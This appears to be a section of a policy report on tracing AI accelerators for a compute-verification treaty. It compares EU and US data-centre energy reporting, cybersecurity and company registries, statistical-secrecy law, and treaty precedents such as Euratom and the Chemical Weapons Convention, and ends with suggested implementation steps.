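
Lakeside 1 was an easy case because one company ran the building and owned every machine in it. At many AI sites, several companies share those roles. The European database has fields for only two companies per site, the data centre's owner and its operator, and the company that runs the accelerators may be neither.

### Five parties behind one rack

Suppose a pension fund owns a 12 MW building and the land it stands on. A colocation company runs the building: it buys the electricity, maintains the cooling and controls who enters. One hall contains 40 racks of GB300 chips, or 2,880 accelerators. A finance company bought the chips and leases them to a cloud provider, whose engineers installed them and keep them running. The cloud provider rents nearly all of this capacity to an AI developer in another country.

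Each party could help an inspector in a different way. The pension fund knows who holds the lease, and the colocation company can open the hall and read its meter. The finance company should have invoices for the chips, probably with serial numbers. The cloud provider knows which machines are running and for which customer, but only the developer knows for certain what those machines are computing. On the treaty form, the finance company is the owner of the chips, the cloud provider is their operator and the developer is the main user.

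The table shows which of the five would appear in the European database if the same racks were in each type of site. In the co-hosting version the cloud provider runs the whole building, and in the enterprise version the developer does.

| Party | Colocation site | Co-hosting site | Enterprise site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | Yes, as owner | Yes, as owner | Yes, as owner |
| Colocation company | Yes, as operator | Not involved | Not involved |
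| Finance company | No | No | No |
| Cloud provider | No | Yes, as operator | Not involved |
| AI developer | No | No | Yes, as operator |

The finance company never appears. At the colocation site the record stops at the door of the hall, since neither of the two companies in it owns or runs an accelerator. (If the pension fund leased its plot from a port authority, the port authority would be missing too, but a treaty body could live with that.)

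Small differences in a lease can change who has to report. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, a developer that rents a whole building and takes over the cooling plant becomes the operator and has to report. If the landlord keeps the cooling plant, the landlord reports instead, even though the same chips run the same computations.

A new tenant field would need separate entries for the company that owns the equipment and the company that runs it. The regulation defines a colocation customer as someone who "owns and manages" equipment in the building. In the example, the finance company owns the chips and the cloud provider manages them, so neither fits the definition. A field that reused this definition could miss every leased accelerator.

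### What happened when landlords asked their tenants

The European form already requires some information that only tenants have, namely server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic. The first reporting rounds therefore tested whether landlords can collect technical data from their tenants.

*European Union Energy Efficiency Directive (EED)*, a customer guide from the large colocation company Equinix, describes how the collection is meant to work. A tenant downloads a spreadsheet of all its cages (locked enclosures inside a shared hall) in the EU, enters the figures for each cage and uploads the file. Tenants had from 15 January to 15 March 2026 to submit their 2025 data, which left Equinix two months before the European deadline. Equinix then adds up the cage figures and reports one total per site.

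At least one landlord, Equinix, has a list that links its tenants to particular cages, but it keeps that list inside the company. It lets only a few teams see the figures and promises to use them only for the totals. Each new upload overwrites the previous one, leaving no history. Equinix also tells tenants to leave out connections to other customers in the same data centre, so if a developer rented accelerators from two cloud providers in one building and linked them, the traffic figures wouldn't show the link.

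The Uptime Institute reported in March 2025 that some tenants of other landlords had refused to provide server and traffic data, saying they had no legal obligation to share it. Some also rejected contract clauses that would have required them to. One colocation operator told Dietrich, the institute's research director for sustainability, that both ordinary businesses and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) had rejected such clauses. Another operator was thinking of sending its tenants a general letter and hoping that nobody would reply.

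Dietrich thinks these tenants are mistaken, because a landlord can't comply without their help and so compliance is a shared responsibility. The wording of the regulation is more favourable to the tenants, since it requires operators to report but places no matching duty on their customers. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* likewise addresses companies that operate a data centre. Unless national law adds a duty for tenants, a landlord has to negotiate one into the contract, and a tenant that occupies a whole building is well placed to refuse.

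Tenants of that kind caused the largest gap, though the institute's two accounts of it differ. In Dietrich's account, from February 2025, the tenants told landlords not to report at all. According to the March briefing, at least two hyperscalers had told landlords to keep all the data confidential in buildings where they were the sole tenant. This is milder, because a landlord could still file a confidential report with the Commission. The motive is easy to understand in either case, because the total for a single-tenant building is that tenant's own figure, which a total for many tenants would conceal.

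On the landlords' side, EUDCA, the European Data Centre Association, argues that colocation landlords can't access data about their tenants' servers and should report only what they directly control. In a separate paper on cybersecurity rules, EUDCA says landlords guarantee never to access those servers. This is a good reason not to expect a landlord to know a tenant's chip models or workloads, and the Uptime Institute agrees that landlords can't check the figures tenants give them. But landlords do know a tenant's name, which is on the lease and every invoice. It is unknown whether tenants would resist the disclosure of their names alone, because the European form has never included them.

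### Direct reporting by equipment operators

The Uptime Institute proposes that whoever runs the equipment, rather than the landlord, report its capacity and traffic directly to the European database, separately for each site. The duty would start at 200 or 250 kW of nominal power. According to the institute, equipment typically draws 40% to 60% of its nominal power, so these thresholds correspond to an actual draw of 80 to 150 kW, a range that includes the 100 kW in which the Commission had expressed an interest.

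A tenant just below 250 kW could run about 170 H100s with their networking equipment, or 70 Rubin chips, equivalent to about 615 H100s at 8-bit precision. The threshold is therefore low enough for any treaty aimed at clusters of a thousand or more in one place. In the example, the cloud provider would have to file a report for its 40 racks, and the authority would then have a record from the company that runs them.

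It is less clear whether the authority would also learn the company's name. In Dietrich's February version, tenants file under a unique anonymous identifier and give another for each data centre. If a national authority holds the key linking both identifiers to names, it can identify the tenant while competitors and statisticians can't. If nobody holds the key, the authority knows only, for example, that tenant 4471 has 6 MW at site 208. It could add up the tenant's equipment across Europe but couldn't contact the company.

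Tenants are likely to object to the work, since a company with equipment in twenty buildings might have to file twenty reports. They may also fear leaks as much as they did when their landlords asked for data. A legal duty doesn't guarantee good data, as the incomplete Dutch forms from Microsoft and Google showed, but an authority can at least pursue a company that has its own duty to report. The briefing doesn't specify whether the 250 kW threshold applies to each site separately. If it does, a company with 200 kW in each of ten buildings would run 2 MW without reaching the threshold anywhere. The developer who rents the chips would still not appear in the reports.

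A verifier can check a landlord's total against the tenants' reports because the database would count the same machines in both, though landlords might complain about the double counting. Suppose the landlord reports 12,000 kW, the cloud provider 6,200 kW, and two other tenants 3,600 kW and 1,500 kW. The tenants' figures add up to 11,300 kW, which leaves 700 kW unaccounted for. If the landlord has only two more tenants, at least one of them is above 250 kW and should have filed. For this check, the landlord has to report the number of tenants, and all the figures have to refer to the same day, because yearly averages would make the comparison less precise.

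So far as the drafts show, the European Commission has not adopted direct reporting. Its March 2026 draft still relied on landlords to collect the figures, anonymously if necessary, and the July changes that Linklaters lists don't include direct reporting.

### The cybersecurity registry

Many of the missing companies already have to register with European governments for cybersecurity purposes. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), or NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties for important industries, including cloud and data centre services. By 17 January 2025, providers had to give the authorities their name, type of business, contacts, the countries they serve, their IP ranges (blocks of internet addresses), and the addresses of their main establishment and other legal establishments in the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, combines the national entries, apart from the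 IP ranges, into one registry. National cybersecurity authorities can request access, but the public can't, and an energy ministry isn't automatically entitled to it.

In the example, the colocation company would register as a data centre provider and the cloud provider as a cloud provider. The registry should therefore include the company that the European database lacks, but it doesn't link that company to the building. A legal establishment is usually an office, and a rented hall with servers but no staff may well not count as one. IP ranges are a poor substitute for the building's address, because a provider can move a range to another data centre in minutes, and accelerators inside a cluster normally use private addresses that are invisible from outside.

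Cloud and data centre providers come under the authority of the country where they have their main establishment. An American cloud company with its European head office in Dublin therefore registers in Ireland, even if all its accelerators are in Sweden. A Swedish official who wanted the company's registry entry would have to request it from ENISA through the Swedish cybersecurity authority.

The registry may also omit companies that run chips only for themselves. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the directive's preamble excludes in-house data centres, although the definition in the directive itself doesn't repeat the exclusion. The exclusion doesn't extend to services for other companies in the same group, so an AI developer that runs its own data centre could be outside the rules, while a subsidiary that runs the same data centre for the rest of the group would probably be covered.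 Member states can also exempt companies that serve only defence and security bodies.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would make the registry easier to match with other records. Companies that have a European Business Wallet, a planned digital identity for businesses, would give its unique identifier. ENISA would receive the IP ranges too, and companies would have two weeks, instead of the current three months, to report changes to their entry in the ENISA registry. The proposal doesn't add data-centre addresses. It still needed approval from the Parliament and the Council in September 2026, according to Bright Defense's *NIS2 Addresses EU Compliance Gaps* (2026).

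Companies' cybersecurity files may link tenants to buildings. NIS2 requires companies to manage security in their supply chains, and the Commission notes that many now send their suppliers long questionnaires. A cloud provider that has sent one to its landlord has a document connecting the two, but it doesn't have to submit it to a registry.

### Company registers and identifiers

Company registers hold a company's legal name, registration number, registered office and usually its directors. In the EU, anyone can look up the basic details, and a linked system gives each limited company a European Unique Identifier. The registered office may be a law firm's address, so it seldom shows where the machines are. France's business register is more helpful because it gives each establishment its own number and address. An operator with staff at a data centre should have an entry there, but a tenant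 with a few cages in another company's data centre may not.

Beneficial-ownership registers record the people who ultimately own or control a company, usually through a stake of more than 25%. Authorities can search them, but members of the public generally have to show a legitimate interest, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down unrestricted access in November 2022. The registers could show who owns or controls a shell company that has rented a data hall. They are much less informative about a subsidiary of a large listed company, because often no individual has a stake that large. The registers also don't list data centre addresses.

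The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that companies need for many financial transactions. The free, public global database lists each company's registered and head-office addresses and, unless the company claims an exemption, the parent companies that include it in their accounts. This makes it the best available tool for grouping subsidiaries by parent, especially when the parent is American or Chinese. But companies that don't trade in financial markets may have no LEI, others let theirs lapse, and the records don't link companies to data centres.

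Norway's register of operators comes closer, because companies have to register for the data centres they run. The Norwegian authority can use an entry to contact the operator and ask where the site is. In a colocation building, though, the landlord normally holds the electricity subscription that triggers the duty to register, so the register, like the European record, probably identifies the landlord but not the tenants who run the chips.

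### Matching the records

These records currently share no identifier, so an official who wants to combine them has to compare names. This works badly when a company has a separate subsidiary for each building or renames a site after buying it. With three additions, officials could match the records routinely.

A permanent site number would stay with the building through every sale and change of name. At present, if a site's name and operator both change, officials can't easily tell whether it was sold or whether it closed and another opened nearby. The planned public label will have a QR code linking to its page in the European database, but the European Commission's March annexes don't specify whether a site keeps the same code when it gets next year's label. If an operator splits a site in two, each half should get a new number with a reference to the old one, and nobody should reuse a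 closed site's number.

A company identifier would replace the typed name. The European Unique Identifier suits companies registered in the EU. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) suits foreign ones, and its records identify many parent companies. With both, an official could find that five tenants, each with 900 accelerators, belong to one group. *A NIS2 pan-European registry for identifying and classifying essential and important entities* (Steen and Shabani, 2025) turns the cybersecurity directive's requirements into a technical design for a shared registry. That registry lists entities, so it would need an extra field for the site number.

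**Start and end dates** are necessary because a tenant can come and go between two annual reports. Suppose the hall in the example had these occupants in 2027:

| Site number | Company | Role | From | To | Installed IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 | Bank | Owns and runs equipment | 1 January 2020 | 31 March 2027 | 2,000 kW |
| 208 | Finance company | Owns equipment | 1 June 2027 | 30 November 2027 | 6,200 kW |
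| 208 | Cloud provider | Runs equipment | 1 June 2027 | 30 November 2027 | 6,200 kW |

The European report due in May 2028 would include this hall at its yearly average, 2,000 × 3/12 + 6,200 × 6/12 = 3,600 kW. The server capacity field would show nothing for it, since the hall was empty on 31 December. But the 2,880 accelerators were there for six months, long enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take them about 160 days at half their maximum 8-bit speed.

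A rule for changes therefore has to require a new row, by a set deadline, whenever a company arrives, leaves or takes over a role. NIS2 already sets such deadlines for company details. Under its two-week limit, the authority would have learned about the cloud provider by mid-June 2027. The same rule should apply when the finance company sells the racks but they stay in place, or when the cloud provider sublets the hall. It would be impractical for customers who rent accelerators by the hour, so the treaty form covers only the largest users and their rough shares.

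To set up the system, an authority would number every building in its energy registry, look up each operator's company identifier, and ask colocation operators for their tenants' identifiers. It could then compare the resulting list with the NIS2 registry. A cloud provider that is in the NIS2 registry but not linked to any building may rent all its computing power from another provider or keep its machines abroad. Otherwise, its machines are in a building the authority has missed, or in a colocation hall whose operator did not list it as a tenant.

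## Legal routes from energy reporting to a treaty declaration

With site numbers, tenants' names and company identifiers in one list, a government could find most of its accelerators. But officials mostly lack the legal permission they need to combine these records and pass the result to foreign governments. The best solution is probably a separate compute register with its own law, which would take its list of sites from the energy registry without copying the energy figures. In Europe, adding chip fields to the energy form would probably be no faster than creating this register, and would leave out military sites.

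### How far the European rating power stretches

The European database is based on Article 33(3) of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which lets the Commission set up a scheme for rating the sustainability of data centres. Under the EU treaties, the Parliament and the Council can delegate only the non-essential parts of a law to the Commission, which must stay within the purpose they set. A new field in the database therefore needs a plausible connection with sustainability. Without one, a company required to fill it in could ask the EU's courts to annul it.

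Some chip fields have that connection. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), the March draft of the new rating rules, left room for indicators of how efficiently computing equipment uses energy. Calculating those for an AI server requires knowing which accelerators it contains. But the Commission justified every change to the reporting rules as a consequence of the label, and it removed the traffic fields partly because the label wouldn't use them. It couldn't justify a chip field that served only a treaty on those grounds.

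| Field a treaty needs | Connection with a sustainability rating | Could Article 33(3) support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed power of servers with accelerators | Helps explain a site's energy use and cooling | Very probably |
| Accelerators by model | Needed to calculate work per kilowatt-hour | Arguably |
| Tenants' names | Tenants' equipment affects the rating; their names don't | Probably not |
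| Interconnect | Switches use power, but the rating ignores which chips they join | Probably not |
| Chips in storage | They use no energy | No |
| Serial numbers | None | No |

Even for the fields at the top of the table, the government would have to pass the data to a treaty body, and the confidentiality rule in the European Commission's 2024 regulation has no exception for treaties. The March draft's exception for the public label was easy to justify, because a rating is only useful if people can see it. An exception for a treaty body has nothing to do with rating data centres, so the Parliament and the Council would probably have to write it into the directive themselves.

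The preamble to the 2024 regulation gives the data a fairly broad purpose, which includes planning and decision-making by member states. An energy ministry that gave a list of names and addresses to the treaty office in the same government could therefore argue that it had kept the data confidential and used it for something the regulation allows.

A 1992 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about Spanish banks, supports this argument up to a point. The Spanish authorities had received copies of information that the Commission collected for its competition investigations. The court barred them from using it as evidence in their own cases but let them consider it when deciding whether to open a case, since officials don't have to suffer "acute amnesia" about what they have read. The judgment interpreted a competition regulation, so it would guide but not bind a court ruling on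 energy data. By analogy, a treaty office could use the database to decide which companies to write to, but would then have to get the chip data from the companies themselves.

A government could also pass a national law requiring operators to send the treaty office a copy of the figures they already report. The confidentiality rule binds the authorities that hold the database, not the operators, who are free to give their own figures to anyone. The Dutch publication of site data has already shown that national rules can make figures public even when EU rules keep them confidential.

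### Statistical secrecy in Europe

The restrictions are stricter for data that a statistics office collects. Regulation 223/2009, the EU's basic law on statistics, allows statisticians to use confidential data collected for European statistics only for statistical purposes, unless the company has unambiguously agreed to another use. Data counts as confidential if it identifies a company directly or indirectly. Removing the company's name is therefore not always enough, because a regional total for large data centres reveals one company's figure if the region has only one such centre.

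Statistics offices can use administrative records, but they can't pass confidential data back for administrative use. The Commission wants the European database to become one of the main sources for Eurostat's figures on data-centre energy, so that operators don't have to report twice. Under the 2024 regulation, only the aggregated data may be used for European statistics. If a national statistics office also received site-level records from a national scheme, its copy would become subject to statistical secrecy. The energy ministry's original would stay under the ministry's own rules, so a treaty office should ask the ministry for the records.

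If a government closed its energy registry to spare companies a form and let the statistics office collect everything, it would lose its only copy of the data that it might lawfully use for a treaty.

### The planned American survey

Form EIA-872, the proposed survey of US data centres, is a statistical collection because it comes under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA).

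The U.S. Code's *Title 44* (2022), which contains the act, defines a statistical purpose as describing groups without identifying their members. Every other use of identifiable data is nonstatistical, including regulation, law enforcement and release under freedom of information law. A treaty declaration that names a site is therefore nonstatistical, even if nobody punishes the company. A national total of accelerators is statistical, and the US government could give it to a treaty body.

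An official who knowingly discloses a company's answers to someone not entitled to them commits a felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. There are a few exceptions, but they don't help a treaty office much:

- EIA can disclose a company's answers for another purpose if the company gives informed consent and the head of the agency approves. A company willing to consent could just as easily send its figures to the treaty office.
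- EIA can give answers to law enforcement to prosecute a company for lying in the survey. This deters false answers but doesn't let inspectors see true ones.
- Congress can obtain data for a statistical purpose, such as overseeing the survey.

American energy data hasn't always had this protection. In the late 1970s EIA required 27 large energy companies to report on their finances, and it was willing to share answers that identified the companies with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware recorded in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979) that an agency receiving the data had to state in writing that it needed the data for its lawful duties and promise not to pass it on, except in certain cases such as legal proceedings. Shell and other companies sued and lost. The U.S. Supreme Court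 declined to hear their appeal in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981), though Justice Powell dissented, noting that the companies had to answer 7,200 separate requests for information.

CIPSEA, first passed in 2002, closed that channel only for data that EIA collects under a pledge of confidentiality and designates as exclusively statistical. EIA therefore chooses, before it sends out the form, whether the restriction will apply. The U.S. Code also allows a statistical agency to collect data for nonstatistical purposes if it keeps that data clearly separate and warns the public in advance. EIA already does this with the names and capacities of power plants, which it publishes.

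EIA could divide Form EIA-872 in the same way, with names, addresses and design capacity in an open part and energy use in a statistical part. It can still make that change, because the comment period is open and the White House budget office has yet to approve the form. Once companies have answered under a pledge of confidentiality, the change can't apply to that year's answers. The utility form that Congress wants to extend to computing sites may be a better source of names, because EIA already publishes much of what utilities report on it.

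EIA's power to ask about chips is also uncertain. In their March 2026 letter, published by Senator Warren's office, Senators Warren and Hawley cited a 1974 law that lets EIA require major energy users to report their energy consumption "and related data". The power rating of AI servers clearly counts as related data. A count of chips by model arguably does too, since the model largely determines how much electricity a server uses. Serial numbers and customers' names are much harder to justify. Maksimov would avoid part of the problem by having Congress order EIA to collect data on AI workloads.

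Congress could also have a regulator collect the energy data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, a 2025 Senate bill called the Clean Cloud Act would let the Environmental Protection Agency, as well as EIA, collect data on data centres' annual electricity use. Data collected by the Environmental Protection Agency wouldn't start out as statistical data. But the bill doesn't mention chips, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

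### Three routes compared

A government could add compute fields to the energy form, create a separate compute register linked to the energy registry by a shared site number, or use the existing energy data only to check declarations. The third option doesn't produce a declaration, so the government would still have to collect chip counts another way.

| | Compute fields on the energy form | Separate register with shared site number | Energy data only as a check |
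|---|---|---|---|
| New law | EU: amended directive. US: a form outside CIPSEA, and probably a new statute | One new statute, which can also implement the treaty | None for comparing totals |
| Speed | EU: around 2030. US: 2028 at the earliest | As fast as the legislature allows | Data already available in Europe |
| Extra burden | A few hours per site | A second return, but only for operators with enough accelerators | None |
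| Defence sites | Exempt in the EU | Can be included | Missing from the EU energy data |
| Risk to candour | High | Moderate, and low if the offices share only names and addresses | Low if only totals leave the energy office |

#### Speed

Adding fields in Europe would be slow, as the Commission's current revision shows. The supporting study started in January 2025 and involved four workshops, two online surveys and 14 interviews. The first labels are due in August 2027, 31 months after the study began, even though they mostly use data that operators already report. Operators would also have to update their record-keeping to cover new fields. Amending the directive would take longer still. The Commission proposed the current version in July 2021, the legislature adopted it in September 2023, and the first data-centre reports were due in September 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

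In the United States, EIA took eight months to go from its first pilots to the formal notice. A chip question that hasn't been piloted would probably have to wait until the second or third year of the survey, unless EIA accepts poor answers at first.

A separate register also needs a law, which can take years to pass. But a government must pass a law to carry out a compute treaty anyway, because someone needs the power to demand chip counts and admit inspectors, and that law can include the register. In Europe, the register might also fit better in the Cloud and AI Development Act, a planned EU law to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI capacity, than in energy law.

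#### Burden

Companies will complain about a second form, but the reporting hours cost too little to decide between the routes. Voltgrid News gives EIA's estimate for Form EIA-872 as 12,200 hours a year at $94.94 an hour, or about $1.16 million for all 1,400 sites. A chip inventory that took another eight hours at every site would add 11,200 hours and $1.06 million, roughly the price of 34 H100s in 2025. A separate register covering only sites with accelerators would cost less in total, even if each return took several times as long.

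#### Defence sites

If the European energy form included fields for chips, the directive's exemption for defence and civil protection would apply to them too. A separate law could require the defence ministry to report through its own channel, giving a total for all bases without exact locations. This would most naturally be a national law, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

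European energy figures leave out exempt sites, so when they are used only to check a declaration, they can match it perfectly even if it omits the same sites. A foreign government should therefore not treat a match as evidence about the declaring state's military computers.

#### Candour

Companies may report less honestly if their energy data can lead to inspections. When Congress passed CIPSEA, it found that declining trust in confidentiality pledges makes statistics less accurate and less complete. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for data centres. The large cloud companies that refused to file in Europe had nothing worse than publicity to fear from disclosure.

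An operator can sometimes avoid reporting a site without lying. Suppose the power supply labels on a site's H100 servers add up to 900 kW, but the servers draw at most about 464 kW. Either figure can pass as nominal power, so the operator can report 900 kW or decide that the site is below the 500 kW threshold and report nothing. Today it has little reason to prefer either figure. If a report led to a chip inspection, it would have a good reason to choose the lower one, which would also make the energy statistics less complete.

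The energy sector already has registers that affect companies' interests. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes a plan under which the grid operator PJM could cut large users' power during shortages. That gives a company a reason to stay below the size limit, perhaps by splitting one large connection into two. But utilities report the data from meters and bills, so their customers have less opportunity to distort it. Governments that want to use energy data for security should start with suppliers' records and interfere as little as possible with operators' own reports.

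Sharing only the directory part of the energy registry would help. A site number, name and address are enough to find the company and demand a chip count. An operator gains little by giving a false address for a building with its own substation. The energy figures can stay with the energy office, which must be able to promise operators that it won't share them.

#### Checking without names

Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), it would be illegal to compare a company's survey answer with its chip declaration to decide whether to inspect the company, because even a check counts as using the data. Statisticians at the Energy Information Administration (EIA) can make the comparison, though, because the law lets them receive data from others. The treaty office would give EIA a copy of the compute register, and EIA would match it with its survey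 and release only a result for the whole group.

For example, EIA might find that data centres above 50 MW used 200 TWh in a year, and that sites in the compute register accounted for 150 TWh. The other quarter would have gone to sites with no declared accelerators. Some of these would be ordinary cloud data centres, but if the treaty office had expected a share of only 10%, it would know to search harder. It would have to find the sites through utility records rather than ask EIA for their names. EIA also couldn't publish a result for a state with only one or two large sites.

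### Euratom: accounts that operators already kept

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is the obvious model for sending operators' records to an international body through a regional one. Its 1957 treaty requires anyone who runs a nuclear installation to describe it to the Commission and keep accounts of the nuclear material there. The Commission issued its first reporting rules in 1959. In April 1973, Euratom, its seven members without nuclear weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed an agreement under which the Commission passes these accounts to the agency.

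The agreement reused the operators' accounts and the Commission's inspectors, but the old forms were inadequate, so in 1976 the Commission replaced the 1959 rules with much more detailed ones. The agreement took effect in February 1977, nearly four years after signature. Operators had to divide their plants into zones, track everything that entered or left each zone, report changes monthly and take a physical inventory about once a year. A further protocol, in force since 2004, added information that material accounts don't contain, such as a description of every building on a nuclear site. Updates to those descriptions for the previous calendar year are due by 15 May, which is also the deadline for European data centres' energy reports.

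Small discrepancies are normal in these accounts, but occasionally one is serious. In 2005 the accounts at the THORP reprocessing plant in England, then under Euratom's control, showed less material than expected. A camera inspection found about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel, containing some 160 kg of plutonium, on the floor of a sealed cell, where a broken pipe had been leaking for months. An inspector could not have told from the accounts alone that the plutonium had leaked rather than been stolen.

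Cooperation between the two bodies was also sometimes awkward. Both sent inspectors to the same plants, and they did not agree on a partnership that cut the duplication until 1992. If the European Commission collected chip counts for a treaty, negotiators would have to settle early whose inspectors visit which sites.

Euratom is a weaker precedent for reusing energy data than it looks. Its accounts were meant to prevent misuse of nuclear material from the beginning, so operators never had a promise that the data would be used only for something else. The Euratom treaty also excludes material for defence, which leaves out very little in countries without nuclear weapons. A similar exclusion in a compute treaty would leave out more, because almost every member state will have military computers.

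### Climate inventories: totals without names

The UN climate convention, in force since 1994, is the largest treaty that relies on energy statistics. Governments estimate the carbon dioxide from a fuel by multiplying the amount burned by an emission factor. A country that burns 1,000 terajoules of natural gas, at a standard factor of 56.1 tonnes per terajoule, reports 56,100 tonnes. The fuel figures come mostly from energy balances that ministries and statistics offices were already compiling long before the convention.

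Governments had to add the emission factors and find new data on sources that energy statistics don't cover, such as cattle, forests and landfills. They also had to document their methods so that foreign experts could review them. Statistical secrecy caused few difficulties, because the treaty requires national totals. If a country has only one plant of some kind, it can merge that plant's emissions into a larger category in its inventory.

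Inventory compilers calculate the main energy figure in two ways. One calculates the fuel supply by adding production and imports, then subtracting exports and additions to stocks. The other adds up the fuel that power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burn. Under the international guidelines, the results should be within about 5% of each other, and a government should explain a large difference.

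The differences can be far larger when the underlying statistics are poor. Guan and colleagues calculated in 2012 that China's provincial energy statistics implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide for 2010 than its national statistics did, a gap larger than Japan's emissions that year. Both sets of statistics were official, and outsiders couldn't tell which was more accurate.

The same double calculation would work for a national total of chips. It would work better than it does for fuel, because chips aren't consumed in use and counting them doesn't require an emission factor that could be disputed. But inspectors couldn't tell from a national total which sites to visit. This isn't a problem for the climate convention, which has no inspectors, so its methods suit an early exchange of totals between governments that aren't ready to name sites.

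### Chemical weapons: a new form for industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, instead has governments collect declarations designed for the treaty. It lists the relevant chemicals in groups and sets thresholds for each group. A plant usually has to be declared if it handles more than one tonne a year of most chemicals in the second group, or makes more than 30 tonnes a year of one in the third. The declaration gives the plant's name, owner or operator, location, and output, either as a figure or as a range. It is due within 90 days after the end of the year. Another declaration, due 60 days before the year begins, covers planned production.

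To implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments could reuse chemical companies' production records and find many of the plants through permits and trade associations. However, nearly all the legal arrangements were new. Each member had to set up a national authority, make violations a crime and protect trade secrets that it sent to the treaty body in The Hague. The convention applies the same rules to military and commercial plants. During a challenge inspection, the host country can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

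The United States began the legal work for the Chemical Weapons Convention too late for its companies to meet the declaration deadline. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, 18 months after the convention took effect. The Commerce Department issued its regulations on 30 December 1999, and companies filed their first declarations in 2000, about three years after the deadline. A similar delay would be a serious problem for a compute treaty, since one or two new generations of accelerators would have appeared in the meantime.

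Discrepancies appear mostly in trade, where the exporter's figure for a chemical often doesn't match the importer's. This happens because a shipment leaves in one year and arrives in the next, one country counts a mixture that the other ignores, or a customs code covers several chemicals. The World Customs Organization later introduced separate codes for many of the most traded chemicals. The parties to a compute treaty should request a customs code for accelerators from the start, because otherwise their figures for chips inside servers will have the same discrepancies.

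The chemical declarations are the best precedent for chips. A list of named accelerator models can serve the same purpose as the list of chemicals. Annual declarations are too slow for equipment that moves, so a compute treaty should require monthly reports of changes, as Euratom does, or something faster. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security collects the chemical declarations, and in 2024 it drafted the rule on computing clusters that was later abandoned. Like its German counterpart, it already has the right staff for this work.

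### The order of steps

A government that chooses a separate register should do most of the work before the treaty takes effect. The steps below start with those that need no new law.

1. **Choose the office.** The authority for chemical declarations or export controls is usually a better choice than the energy ministry, because companies already expect it to deal with security. The energy office keeps its own forms and its promise of confidentiality.

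2. **Build the site list.** Officials can begin with grid connections, permits and, from August 2027, the public European labels. They then ask the energy registry for names and addresses, once their lawyers have confirmed that this is allowed. Each building gets a permanent number, which the energy registry adds to its own record.

3. **Run a voluntary trial.** A dozen large operators count their accelerators by model on the same day and note what they couldn't find out. At least two of them should be colocation operators with uncooperative tenants, since that is where the form is most likely to fail. The trial should cost little, and it will show which definitions need changing before they become law.

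4. **Pass the law before ratifying the treaty.** It should place the duty to report on whoever runs the accelerators, and make landlords name their tenants. It also needs penalties, a deadline for reporting changes and a separate channel for the defence ministry. The most important clause is the one on data sharing. It could let the office use the energy registry's site numbers, names and addresses to find companies, forbid it to demand their energy figures from the registry, and let it send chip declarations to the treaty body in confidence. If the office needs energy figures for a particular site, it should have to ask the operator for them, as part of the chip declaration.

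5. **Hold the first compulsory count.** Every operator above the threshold reports its accelerators on one date, including those in storage. The defence ministry counts on the same day, so that chips can't move between the civilian and military totals.

6. **Reconcile the results.** The office compares the counts with sales and import records by model, and with the power that each operator has declared. The statistics office compares the whole register with its energy survey and reports only the overall gap. The office then writes to the companies whose numbers don't add up, and corrects the register before any foreign inspector sees it.

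7. **Submit the declaration with its known gaps.** A government that admits it couldn't trace 3% of its imported chips will look more trustworthy than one whose figures match perfectly. Notices of change should start the day after the count, even if the treaty body isn't ready to receive them, because otherwise the government would have to count everything again.
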